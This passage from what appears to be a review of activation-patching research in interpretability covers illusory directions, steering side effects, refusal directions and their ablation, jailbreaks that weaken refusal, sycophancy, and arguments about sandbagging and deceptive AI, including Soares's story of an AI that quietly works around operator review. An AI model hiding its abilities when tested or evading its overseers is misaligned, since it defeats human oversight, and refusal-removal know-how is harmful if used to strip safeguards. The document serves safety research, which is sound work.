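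Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. An MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Information in the stream usually leaves traces in those dimensions. The layer can also write along nearly any direction of the stream, including the one that later heads read. DAS only has to combine a direction that carries the traces with one that changes what those heads read. It found an even stronger direction when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so the layer's position in the network matters more than what it has learned.

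The same mechanism affects attempts to locate facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole layer had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that in layers 20 to 35, such an intervention closely approximates ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored there. The similarity between the two interventions could explain this finding.

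### Tests and replies

Makelov and colleagues recommend also patching the whole component, and removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore to see whether the effect survives, as it did for their direction in the residual stream. They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no earlier signal at a token position can bypass a patch there. The direction should also match what is known about the circuit. The steering heads write along the direction found in the stream, which had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the name movers' attention.

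They also consider whether the MLP might carry the signal in two directions whose effects cancel, an objection that would apply to any null result for a whole component. The three-unit network can be described this way, since 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), which is x − x for every input. Patching h₁ + h₂ then changes only the first of two opposing signals. Algebra alone can't rule this description out. But Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP on such a route contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since the effect also appears with random weights. For this layer, the null result was therefore better evidence of what the model normally does.

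Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as reflecting how networks represent information. They argue that the proposed test would reject even the unit s, which does carry the signal. They treat all three units as one layer and remove the part of s's direction that the output weights ignore. This leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

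However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would widen the gap, but rescaling gives an output of 5, so s passes the test. The misleading direction then passes too, because the output weights of a network with a single output use only one direction. The test distinguishes the two directions if we apply it to the MLP units alone. Removing the ignored unit h₁ leaves h₂, and patching h₂ changes nothing.

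They are still right, more broadly, that natural activations often vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a good direction may also contain an ignored part. The important question is whether the effect remains when that part is removed.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the search failed because the direction it found flips only 4.2% of answers. They point out that a patch could remove half of a very small logit difference without changing the model's behavior. But the average difference here was about 3.5 logits, so the patch removed roughly 1.6, which matters in a circuit where several components contribute. Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues tested the name direction on new names and sentences, but they learned each fact direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair.

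### Activations that no prompt produces

The misleading patch in the three-unit network works by giving h₂ a value it never normally has. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often create unnatural activations like this. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

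Grant and colleagues tested difference-of-means patches, sparse autoencoders (which rebuild activations from a learned set of features) and a version of DAS. With each method, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other.

This isn't always a problem. A change has no effect on a layer's output if the layer's weights ignore it. But an unnatural activation can also switch on a unit that is otherwise silent. In one of their examples, a network has four input activations, and two inputs belong to each class:

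- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference of the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One hidden unit computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄), which is 0 for all four natural inputs. Adding the difference to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. That output alone switches the network's answer to A. Adding the difference to the second class B input also switches the answer to A, but through a unit that natural class A inputs activate. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both patches as successes.

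Such a patch may also have a side effect in only some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives the expected answer in one context and an unrelated third answer in another.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, directions trained with the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But they acknowledge that these closer activations could still switch on silent units, and they have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

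### Directions that don't contain the answer

Even a direction that reliably produces the right answer may not represent that answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task. Each vector was the average activation over prompts with worked examples minus the average over prompts without them. The experiment covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

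For each task and model, Nadaf tested whether steering, or adding the vector, produced correct answers. He also tested whether the answer was readable from the activations without steering, by applying the model's final matrix at each layer and looking for the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. With a threshold of 10% accuracy, both tests succeeded in 58 of 72 cases. In ten cases, steering worked but the answer wasn't readable at any layer, and in three the answer was readable but steering failed. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the right answer was readable at most 5.6% of the time.

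A small nonlinear classifier could recover the answer in five of the ten cases where the simpler test had failed. The function vectors mostly mapped to unrelated tokens, even when steering was more than 90% accurate. Nadaf concludes that a function vector works like an instruction that later layers carry out.

Part of the gap may come from how he scored the two tests. He counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, usually up to five tokens, but in the reading test he looked only for the answer's first token in the next position. On the capitals task, that token was among the top ten at most 7.8% of the time, even after successful steering. If this figure includes the last layer, the model must often have begun its reply with something else. The interpretation as an instruction is still plausible, but the ten cases are weaker evidence that the answer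 was hidden.

### Collateral damage

Localizing a behavior to a direction also requires that changing the direction leave other behaviors alone. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured this for steering methods meant to repair jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help. The paper calls these methods "activation patching", but they steer the model and don't test causes.

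For each of 50 failures per model, they generated 19 variants of the harmful prompt and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful prompts and still answer the harmless ones. They also tested general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark. The table shows two of their four methods. AST adds a refusal direction on every prompt, while CAST adds it only when the prompt's activations match a certain pattern.

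| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no steering | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |

CAST barely changed the MMLU scores, but it made both models refuse many more harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. A general benchmark can therefore miss damage close to the behavior being changed. With a method called AlphaSteer, the damage showed up in the general benchmark instead. On Qwen2.5 3B, it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 40.1% to 92.5%, and the model still answered 94.2% of the similar harmless ones, but the MMLU score fell by 4.9 points.

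### Tracing a direction back to components

Researchers can use a direction to change the behavior, but many mechanisms could produce the same value along it. To find the components responsible, we can measure how much each one writes along the direction. In the example of a hundred heads, each head writes 0.1, and this measurement avoids the noise that later layers add to the logits.

In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues trained a separate DAS direction for each head in layer 8 and found that none could flip the model's answer by changing the order of the names. The two most important heads together flipped less than 20% of answers. A direction in the layer's combined attention output flipped about 48%, and one in the residual stream after the layer flipped about 70%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the heads. But flipped answers are a coarse measure, and one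 of the two most important heads, L8H6, ranked first by noising effect in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used a graded measure to study how a model assembles a word from several tokens. Patching one head in layer 1 closed 17% of the gap between the two runs, patching two others together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. Patching the layer's whole attention output closed 53%, with many other heads accounting for the difference. The three heads' outputs pointed only weakly toward the word's usual embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. This direction differs for every word, so a single fixed direction wouldn't capture what the heads do.

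Finding the heads that write along a direction doesn't explain what causes them to do so. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks heads by their contribution to a misalignment direction, but cautions that misalignment may first arise at a different layer from the one where it measures the direction.

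## General arguments about whether harmful behavior has a compact cause

Most of the experiments described so far concern names, rhymes and other small tasks. Safety researchers care more about behaviors such as deception, and want to know whether these have a compact cause, meaning a small set of components, directions or positions that controls them. No general argument for or against a compact cause settles the question, but each leads to a testable prediction.

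### Small changes to a finished model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives the model most of its abilities, and fine-tuning on much less data then shapes how it behaves. A behavior that first appears during fine-tuning might be a small addition to a model that otherwise works as before.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning adds a rank-one change to a single weight matrix W:

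new output = Wx + (v · x) u

Here x is the input to the matrix, and u and v are fixed vectors. The matrix's new output differs from the old one only along u, by an amount that depends on the single number v · x. Removing the added term restores the original model exactly, so the new behavior has a compact cause even if it looks complicated from outside.

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices, so even a low-rank change to each can involve many directions in total. Llama 3.1 8B has seven large weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, and a rank-32 change to all of them could involve 7,168 directions. A small change can also activate a large existing mechanism. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining.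 They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. In such cases, the mechanism that turns the knowledge on or off may be compact even if the knowledge is spread widely.

If the argument is right, copying activations from the base model into a few sites of the fine-tuned model, on the same prompt, should remove the new behavior and little else. *Weight Patching* reports a related test, in which the instruction to write in capitals seemed to come from early neurons acting collectively. The argument does not cover behaviors a model learned in pretraining.

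### One decision behind many outputs

A model that hides its abilities during a test has to answer many test questions wrongly and still answer correctly elsewhere. Suppose it answers 20 questions, judges separately each time whether it is being tested, and is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 judgments will be right only 36% of the time. For all 20 to be right 99% of the time, each would have to be right 99.95% of the time. Making the judgment once and letting every answer depend on it would be simpler, and would give researchers one variable to patch.

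Separate judgments can make correlated errors because they all depend on the same prompt. An obvious cue, such as the words "this is an evaluation", could shift all the answers together even if the model has no shared internal variable. A good test would therefore keep an ambiguous prompt fixed, patch the candidate variable, and check whether all the answers change together. Even a shared variable might be compact only as a direction in activation space, since many attention heads could write to it.

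### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Another reason to expect compact causes comes from *The Architecture of Complexity*, in which the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) argued that complex systems usually consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems in turn. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and combines those, so he loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which still supports his point that systems with stable intermediate forms evolve much faster.

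Simon called many such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within a component interact much more densely and rapidly than the components do with each other (Augier and Simon, 2000). In his example of an insulated building, each room's temperature changes almost independently in the short run, and over longer periods it depends on the other rooms only in aggregate. If neural networks are nearly decomposable, a researcher could study the part responsible for a behavior without tracing every connection to the rest of the network.

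Simon's watchmaker story gives little reason to expect neural networks to be nearly decomposable. Training adjusts all the weights slightly at each step, and nothing falls apart between steps. Even if a network were nearly decomposable, its subsystems might not match its heads and layers. Simon identified social subsystems by who interacts with whom rather than by who lives close together, and noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. The residual stream allows similar interactions between distant layers of a transformer. He also described "flat" hierarchies, such as a diamond, in which a huge number of similar parts belong directly to the whole. A behavior with a hundred equal contributors would have this structure.

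Researchers could test near-decomposability with the pairwise corrections that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call xINT. If a network is nearly decomposable, these corrections should be large within certain groups of components and close to zero between groups. Li and Subramani's six task circuits shared many MLP layers, which suggests that whole layers are too coarse to form such groups.

### Deception without a part of its own

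Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, argues that deception is not a simple property of an AI's thoughts, because an AI can arrive at it by combining ordinary ways of thinking, none of which is deceptive by itself. Deceiving its operators may help the AI reach its goals, and a good general problem-solver finds and uses facts like this.

He illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology lab run by people. Its developers have trained it to suppress any thought that might lead to deception. Long instructions cause delays because the operators stop to review them, but the AI can't think about the review. It notices only that the delays are growing, and calculates a risk of more than 1% that the lab will lock up for 200 years.

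The AI looks for what causes the delays, but one line of reasoning stalls when it gets too close to the operators. A monitoring process detects the stall and applies a general technique, translating the problem into an abstract graph. Some points represent operators, and the connection weights represent how carefully each operator checks. Searching the graph yields a solution, which is to send about a dozen small requests first and wait for a particular weekday. The trained suppression has never applied to graphs, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games or network routing.

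Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to reason in stranger ways. He thinks developers could in principle solve the problem by building either an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve or one that never combines its thoughts in a deceptive way. He thinks the second would require understanding the AI's thinking in great depth. Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, replied that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalize deception. He also asked why the AI would use translation into a graph instead of something more mundane. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major labs who proposed simply penalizing deception, and that training an AI to report its reasoning faithfully has a similar problem.

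Soares's argument is about training, but it implies that sites found by patching to control one kind of deception should fail to control another. Any set of sites that controls every kind should also be necessary for general planning. A researcher might still repair each case separately, as *When Skills Fail to Compose* did for failures that had no common location. The argument is hard to test on weak models, because Soares expects their deception to be easy to train away.

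However, deceptive behavior can have a compact cause even if no part of the system is specifically for deception. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and pause there. The post concludes that the deception was a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms. Yet an organism that pauses only during tests must respond to some difference between a test and ordinary life. Removing that response would end the deception, so it is a plausible target for an intervention even though it only serves to recognize tests.

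### Complexity and the record of localization

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers can reduce large models to simple mechanisms. They compare these models to the brain and to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. Both the brain and the weather involve huge numbers of parts that interact through weak, nonlinear connections.

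They also argue that a short explanation is unlikely to capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were enough, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Shortening the explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against a compact cause of a single behavior. Identifying five heads out of 1,024 takes only about 43 bits, which is enough to specify where to intervene but not what the heads compute. The point about rare cases still applies, because an intervention that works on typical prompts may fail on unusual ones.

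Hendrycks and Hiscott's main example from a large language model is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, this should be typical, and ablating more and more components should weaken a harmful behavior gradually, with no small set doing much more damage than random sets of the same size. They note that models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, and take this as a sign that single components explain little. But backup components could produce the same result, so it doesn't show that causes are diffuse.

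*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. But being unable to predict a system doesn't prevent us from controlling it. For example, a single setting can turn off one of a program's functions even if nobody can predict the program's output without running it.

Localization also has a mixed record in other sciences. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, examines how scientists divide a system's activity into functions and then look for the part that performs each one. In the early nineteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall assigned character traits to separate regions of the brain, mostly wrongly. In 1897, Eduard Buchner showed that juice from crushed yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he credited a single substance, which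 he named zymase. Biochemists later found that fermentation takes about a dozen enzymes working in sequence.

Buchner's mistake was still useful because it led others to look for the chemistry inside the juice. Bechtel and Richardson therefore treat localization as a fallible but useful strategy, one that may fail in networks of simple connected units. For patching, this history suggests that a component that looks like the whole cause will often be one of several steps. We can check this by noising the components that feed into it and those that read from it.

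### Tasks chosen because they are tractable

Safety researchers also tend to choose tractable tasks, which can make compact causes look more common than they are. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why a model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user states a harmful purpose. They chose this form of withholding because it is simple to trigger, easy to measure and unambiguous. Withholding information over a long conversation is harder to trigger, measure and identify.

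The choice of prompts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, responds to a finding by the company Goodfire that pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's loss by only 2.9%. The average increase can be small even when the effect on rare behavior is large. If a harmful behavior accounts for one token in 10,000 and pruning raises the loss on those tokens by 10, that adds only 0.001 to the average.

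Simon wrote that important systems that are complex but not hierarchical may largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, we would see mostly decomposable systems even if most systems are not decomposable.

Harmful behaviors in released models may be a biased sample in the other direction. Safety training presumably removes the behaviors that are easiest to change, so those that remain could have less compact causes than average. Researchers could address both biases by choosing behaviors at random from a list drawn up in advance and reporting every result. If the list were long and all 20 behaviors sampled from it had a compact cause, we could be 95% confident that more than 86% of the behaviors on the list do. If none of the 20 did, we could be 95% confident that the share is below 14%.

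### A handle instead of a mechanism

Safety work may not require a full mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges methods by whether they help with specific safety problems. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers used a steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. They derived the vector from a single pair of prompts and understood little of what happened inside the model, but steering with it raised the model's measured rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to about 8%.

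On this view, the practical question is whether a small intervention can reliably change a behavior. Changing a direction shared by a hundred attention heads would be one such intervention. Hendrycks and Hiscott partly agree, since they recommend controlling models through patterns of activity across many neurons. Nanda and colleagues list self-repair as one of the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering.

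A way to control a model may stop working without warning if researchers don't understand why it works. If Soares is right, a model could reach the same deceptive plan by a route that doesn't use the direction researchers control. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether steering removed the model's awareness of being tested or changed its behavior as a side effect. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging research by its interventions crowds out work that produces understanding. In a discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter similarly objected to focusing on work that produces results within ten years, and another replied that most progress comes from incremental steps.

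Some obstacles affect both handles and mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes the problems of how to divide a network into the right units and how to validate a proposed explanation. Until researchers solve the first problem, a failure to find a compact cause may only mean that they searched among the wrong units.

### What poor generalization would imply

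Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from trying to fully decompose models toward work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason is the growing need to investigate misaligned behavior. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

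This could mean that behavior in each context has its own cause, so that no single intervention would change all of them. But training can generalize poorly even when there is a shared cause. Suppose a model's tendency to deceive in context 1 is the sum of a shared variable s and nine variables that matter only there, while its tendency in context 2 is s plus a separate term:

y₁ = s + b₁ + b₂ + … + b₉

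y₂ = s + c

Gradient descent on context 1 alone changes s and the nine b variables equally. Lowering y₁ by 2 therefore lowers each variable by 0.2, so y₂ falls by only 0.2, which is 10% of the change in y₁. Patching s, by contrast, would change y₁ and y₂ by the same amount.

Good generalization doesn't establish a compact cause either, because training can change many separate mechanisms at once. Two studies from 2026 found such generalization. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in May that training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of admirable AIs improved behavior in very different situations, while demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The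 best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

A more direct test would compare a context where training reduced the behavior with one where it didn't. Researchers would find a site or direction that controls the behavior in the first context and patch it in the second. If the behavior changes there too, the contexts share a cause that training didn't alter enough. If it doesn't change, and a positive control shows that the patch took effect, the contexts probably have separate causes, though each could still be compact.

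## Patching studies of refusal, sycophancy and emergent misalignment

Safety behaviors are easiest to test when they appear in a single response, because researchers can score each reply without following the model through a long task. Refusal is the best-studied example. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a simple classifier can usually detect these refusals.

### One refusal direction or several

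In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in many chat models. They computed it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the stream at every layer and token position made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) repeated the removal in four models with the same result. It also found that six kinds of jailbreak prompt weaken the direction, by up to 83%.

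These results localize refusal to a direction but not to specific components. Removing the direction at every layer prevents backup components in later layers from restoring the signal along it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether all refusals share this direction. They computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

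Yet adding any of the eleven had almost the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. For example, the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Refusing nearly everything leaves little room for the directions to differ, but they also produced similar trade-offs between right and wrong refusals when the steering was weaker.

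Removing a direction gave a different picture. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

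Joad and colleagues also write that removing the general safety direction makes refusals in the safety categories collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma.

An invented example shows how adding any direction can cause refusal even though removing one does little. Suppose each direction combines a shared direction c with a part of its own:

rᵢ = (c + eᵢ) / √2

Here c and all the eᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so any two of the eleven directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding any rᵢ pushes the stream along c. But if the model's refusal signal lies along c, removing one rᵢ takes away only half of it, while removing the average of all eleven takes away 92%.

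Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders. A small core of features appeared in every category, while many others appeared in only a few and matched particular styles or topics. They also cite Prakash and colleagues on refusal features that, like backup components, stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

Knowledge-based refusals may be partly traceable to individual attention heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scored heads by how well they align with a direction specific to these refusals. Removing the top-scoring heads had an effect that removing other heads did not. Late MLP layers also contributed, and the computation seemed more distributed in Gemma.

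### Transplanting refusal into another model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal in a model's weights. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many harmful prompts the second model refused. Their larger test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, originally answered.

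| Weights copied | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All attention layers | 8 |
| All MLP layers | 61 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11, the best block of four | 13 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that the MLP weights carry most of the refusal behavior. However, this model's MLP layers contain about seven times as many weights as its attention layers, so the comparison isn't matched for size. The two transplants restored at most 69 refusals between them. The other 31 or more must require both kinds of weights, or weights that neither transplant included.

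The effect of copying a block also depends on which others are copied. Copying the MLPs in layers 16–19 alone restored at most 7 refusals, but copying them once layers 8–11 had been copied raised the total from 13 to 29. A greedy search reached 64 refusals with six of the seven blocks, and adding the last block lowered this to 61. This drop could be chance, especially since the search chose and scored blocks on the same prompts. But refusals also dropped at some point in five of six searches on smaller sets of prompts. In one, adding the last block lowered refusals from 24 to 19 out of 30.

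Layers 8–11 ranked first in all six searches, across two pairs of models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the second pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, no single block restored more than 2 of 30 refusals, although all the MLP layers together restored up to 21. In one search, layers 8–11 restored no refusals and ranked first because the researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. The experiments suggest a depth at which the contributions are largest, but not a small set of weights that is enough for refusal.

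The transplants also transferred unwanted refusals. With all the MLP weights copied, the Qwen model refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refuses. Copying only layers 8–11 transferred one of these errors and 13 correct refusals.

Two other findings about refusal seem to conflict. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that no single attention head was necessary for refusal in a small Qwen model. Other researchers have reported that single neurons can control whether a model refuses.

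Both can be true because heads and neurons are different units. If many heads carry the signal that a request is harmful, the model can lose any one of them and still refuse. A neuron in a later MLP layer could respond to their combined output, and changing it would then have a large effect. A search limited to attention heads would miss that neuron. The large effect of the MLP weights in Zong and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation plausible, but confirming it would require testing heads and neurons in the same model on the same prompts.

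### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong regard dependence on a single direction as a design flaw. Engineers often build safety systems so that a partial failure leaves them in a safe state, whereas in ordinary chat models the loss of one direction is enough to stop refusals. They therefore train models to have redundant ways of refusing:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
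2. Remove this direction and all those found in earlier rounds, at every layer and token position.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts under these conditions, while keeping its normal answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison model, removing only the newest direction in each round, and removing all ten of that model's directions after training raised the share to 97%. The two models had the same architecture and training data, so the amount of redundancy depended on how the researchers trained them. A null result for one chat model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both behave the same way.

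The experiment doesn't show that the model has ten independent ways to refuse. The last round trained the model under the same conditions as the final test, and its success at refusing under those conditions means that something outside the ten directions is enough for refusal. When the researchers added the directions one at a time on harmless prompts, only three made the model answer fewer than 10% of them.

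Directions 1 to 5 were active together on harmful prompts, as we would expect if refusal were overdetermined. Directions 6 to 10 were almost inactive. They could be backups, but Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction captures.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks on the retrained models succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with averages of 11% to 48% for the original models. The best competing defense averaged 2.1%, and the difference between the two defenses narrowly missed statistical significance. This redundancy may make a model safer, but it also makes refusal harder to trace, because removing one direction no longer reveals much.

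Researchers could use these models to test their methods. Mueller recommended building networks with deliberate redundancy, which the compiled programs behind InterpBench mostly lack. In these models, researchers know which directions the training made dispensable, so they could check whether a search detects that refusal no longer depends on them.

### Sycophancy under peer pressure

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) studied a form that can arise when several models work together. They selected 400 multiple-choice questions for which Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer a probability above 80%. In the pressured run, they added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a line saying that all three agreed. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 76.4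 percentage points.

They then copied the residual stream from the clean run, which had no such arguments, into the pressured run. They patched one layer at a time, at the last token before the answer.

| Layer patched | Probability restored | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 or later | about 0.74 | about 97% |

The pattern was nearly the same in Mistral 7B, where the effect also rose between layers 14 and 18.

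Patching the whole residual stream at the last token has to work if the layer is late enough, because the model computes its answer from that stream. If the patch comes too early, later attention layers can copy information from the other models' arguments again and bring back the wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows that the last token receives the decisive information mostly between layers 12 and 18, but not whether a small mechanism in those layers causes the sycophancy.

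Patching the residual stream doesn't show how many components are involved. By layer 16, the stream contains the outputs of 512 attention heads and 16 MLP layers, and the patch replaces all of them at once at the last token. One head could produce the curve in the table, but so could a hundred heads that each contribute 1%.

To locate the effect more precisely, Kumarappan and Mujoo separately patched the attention output and the MLP output of individual layers. Patching the attention output restored 0.230 of the probability at layer 14 and 0.547 at layer 17, while patching the MLP output had almost no effect at either layer. At layer 16, patching the whole stream closed 87% of the gap, but this recovery came entirely from earlier layers, as patching either of layer 16's own outputs slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

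This is good evidence that attention matters, though each of these patches replaced the combined output of 32 heads. The evidence against the MLPs is weaker because the researchers restored one MLP layer at a time, which would miss an AND gate formed by several layers.

The study also tested a direction, the average difference between pressured and clean activations at layer 25. Subtracting a multiple of it lowered the probability of the wrong answer that the other models had argued for by 32.5 percentage points, but raised the probability of the right answer by only 10.5. Most of the remaining 22 points went to the other two wrong answers. Subtracting the direction reduces conformity without restoring accuracy, so the direction controls only part of the behavior.

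The prompt can contain redundant causes. In another experiment, Kumarappan and Mujoo varied how many of four advising models argued for the wrong answer. They counted a question as flipped if the model's activation at layer 25 was closer to those typical of the wrong answer than to those typical of the right one. The percentages below are therefore based on activations rather than written answers.

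| Advisers who were wrong | Arguments in the user's message | Arguments presented as the model's own earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | below 13% | 6.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 12.75% | 60.25% |
| 4 of 4 | 80.25% | 97.5% |

When the advisers' opinions appeared in the user's message, the model usually gave the wrong answer only if every adviser supported it. In the other format, three advisers were often enough, so changing one opinion had a smaller effect. The same argument can therefore be necessary in one context and partly redundant in another, and a patching result from one prompt format may not hold in a different one. Changing an adviser's opinion isn't quite the same as removing a cause, because the dissenting adviser also argued for the right answer.

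Models without training from human feedback were at least as susceptible to sycophancy as models with it in 10 of 12 comparisons, although many researchers blame sycophancy on that training. This weakness was already present after pretraining, so the argument that fine-tuning adds a small, separable change doesn't apply here.

### Emergent misalignment in three fine-tuned models

Emergent misalignment can occur when a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, and then gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for this behavior in separately fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines whether such models also share attention heads.

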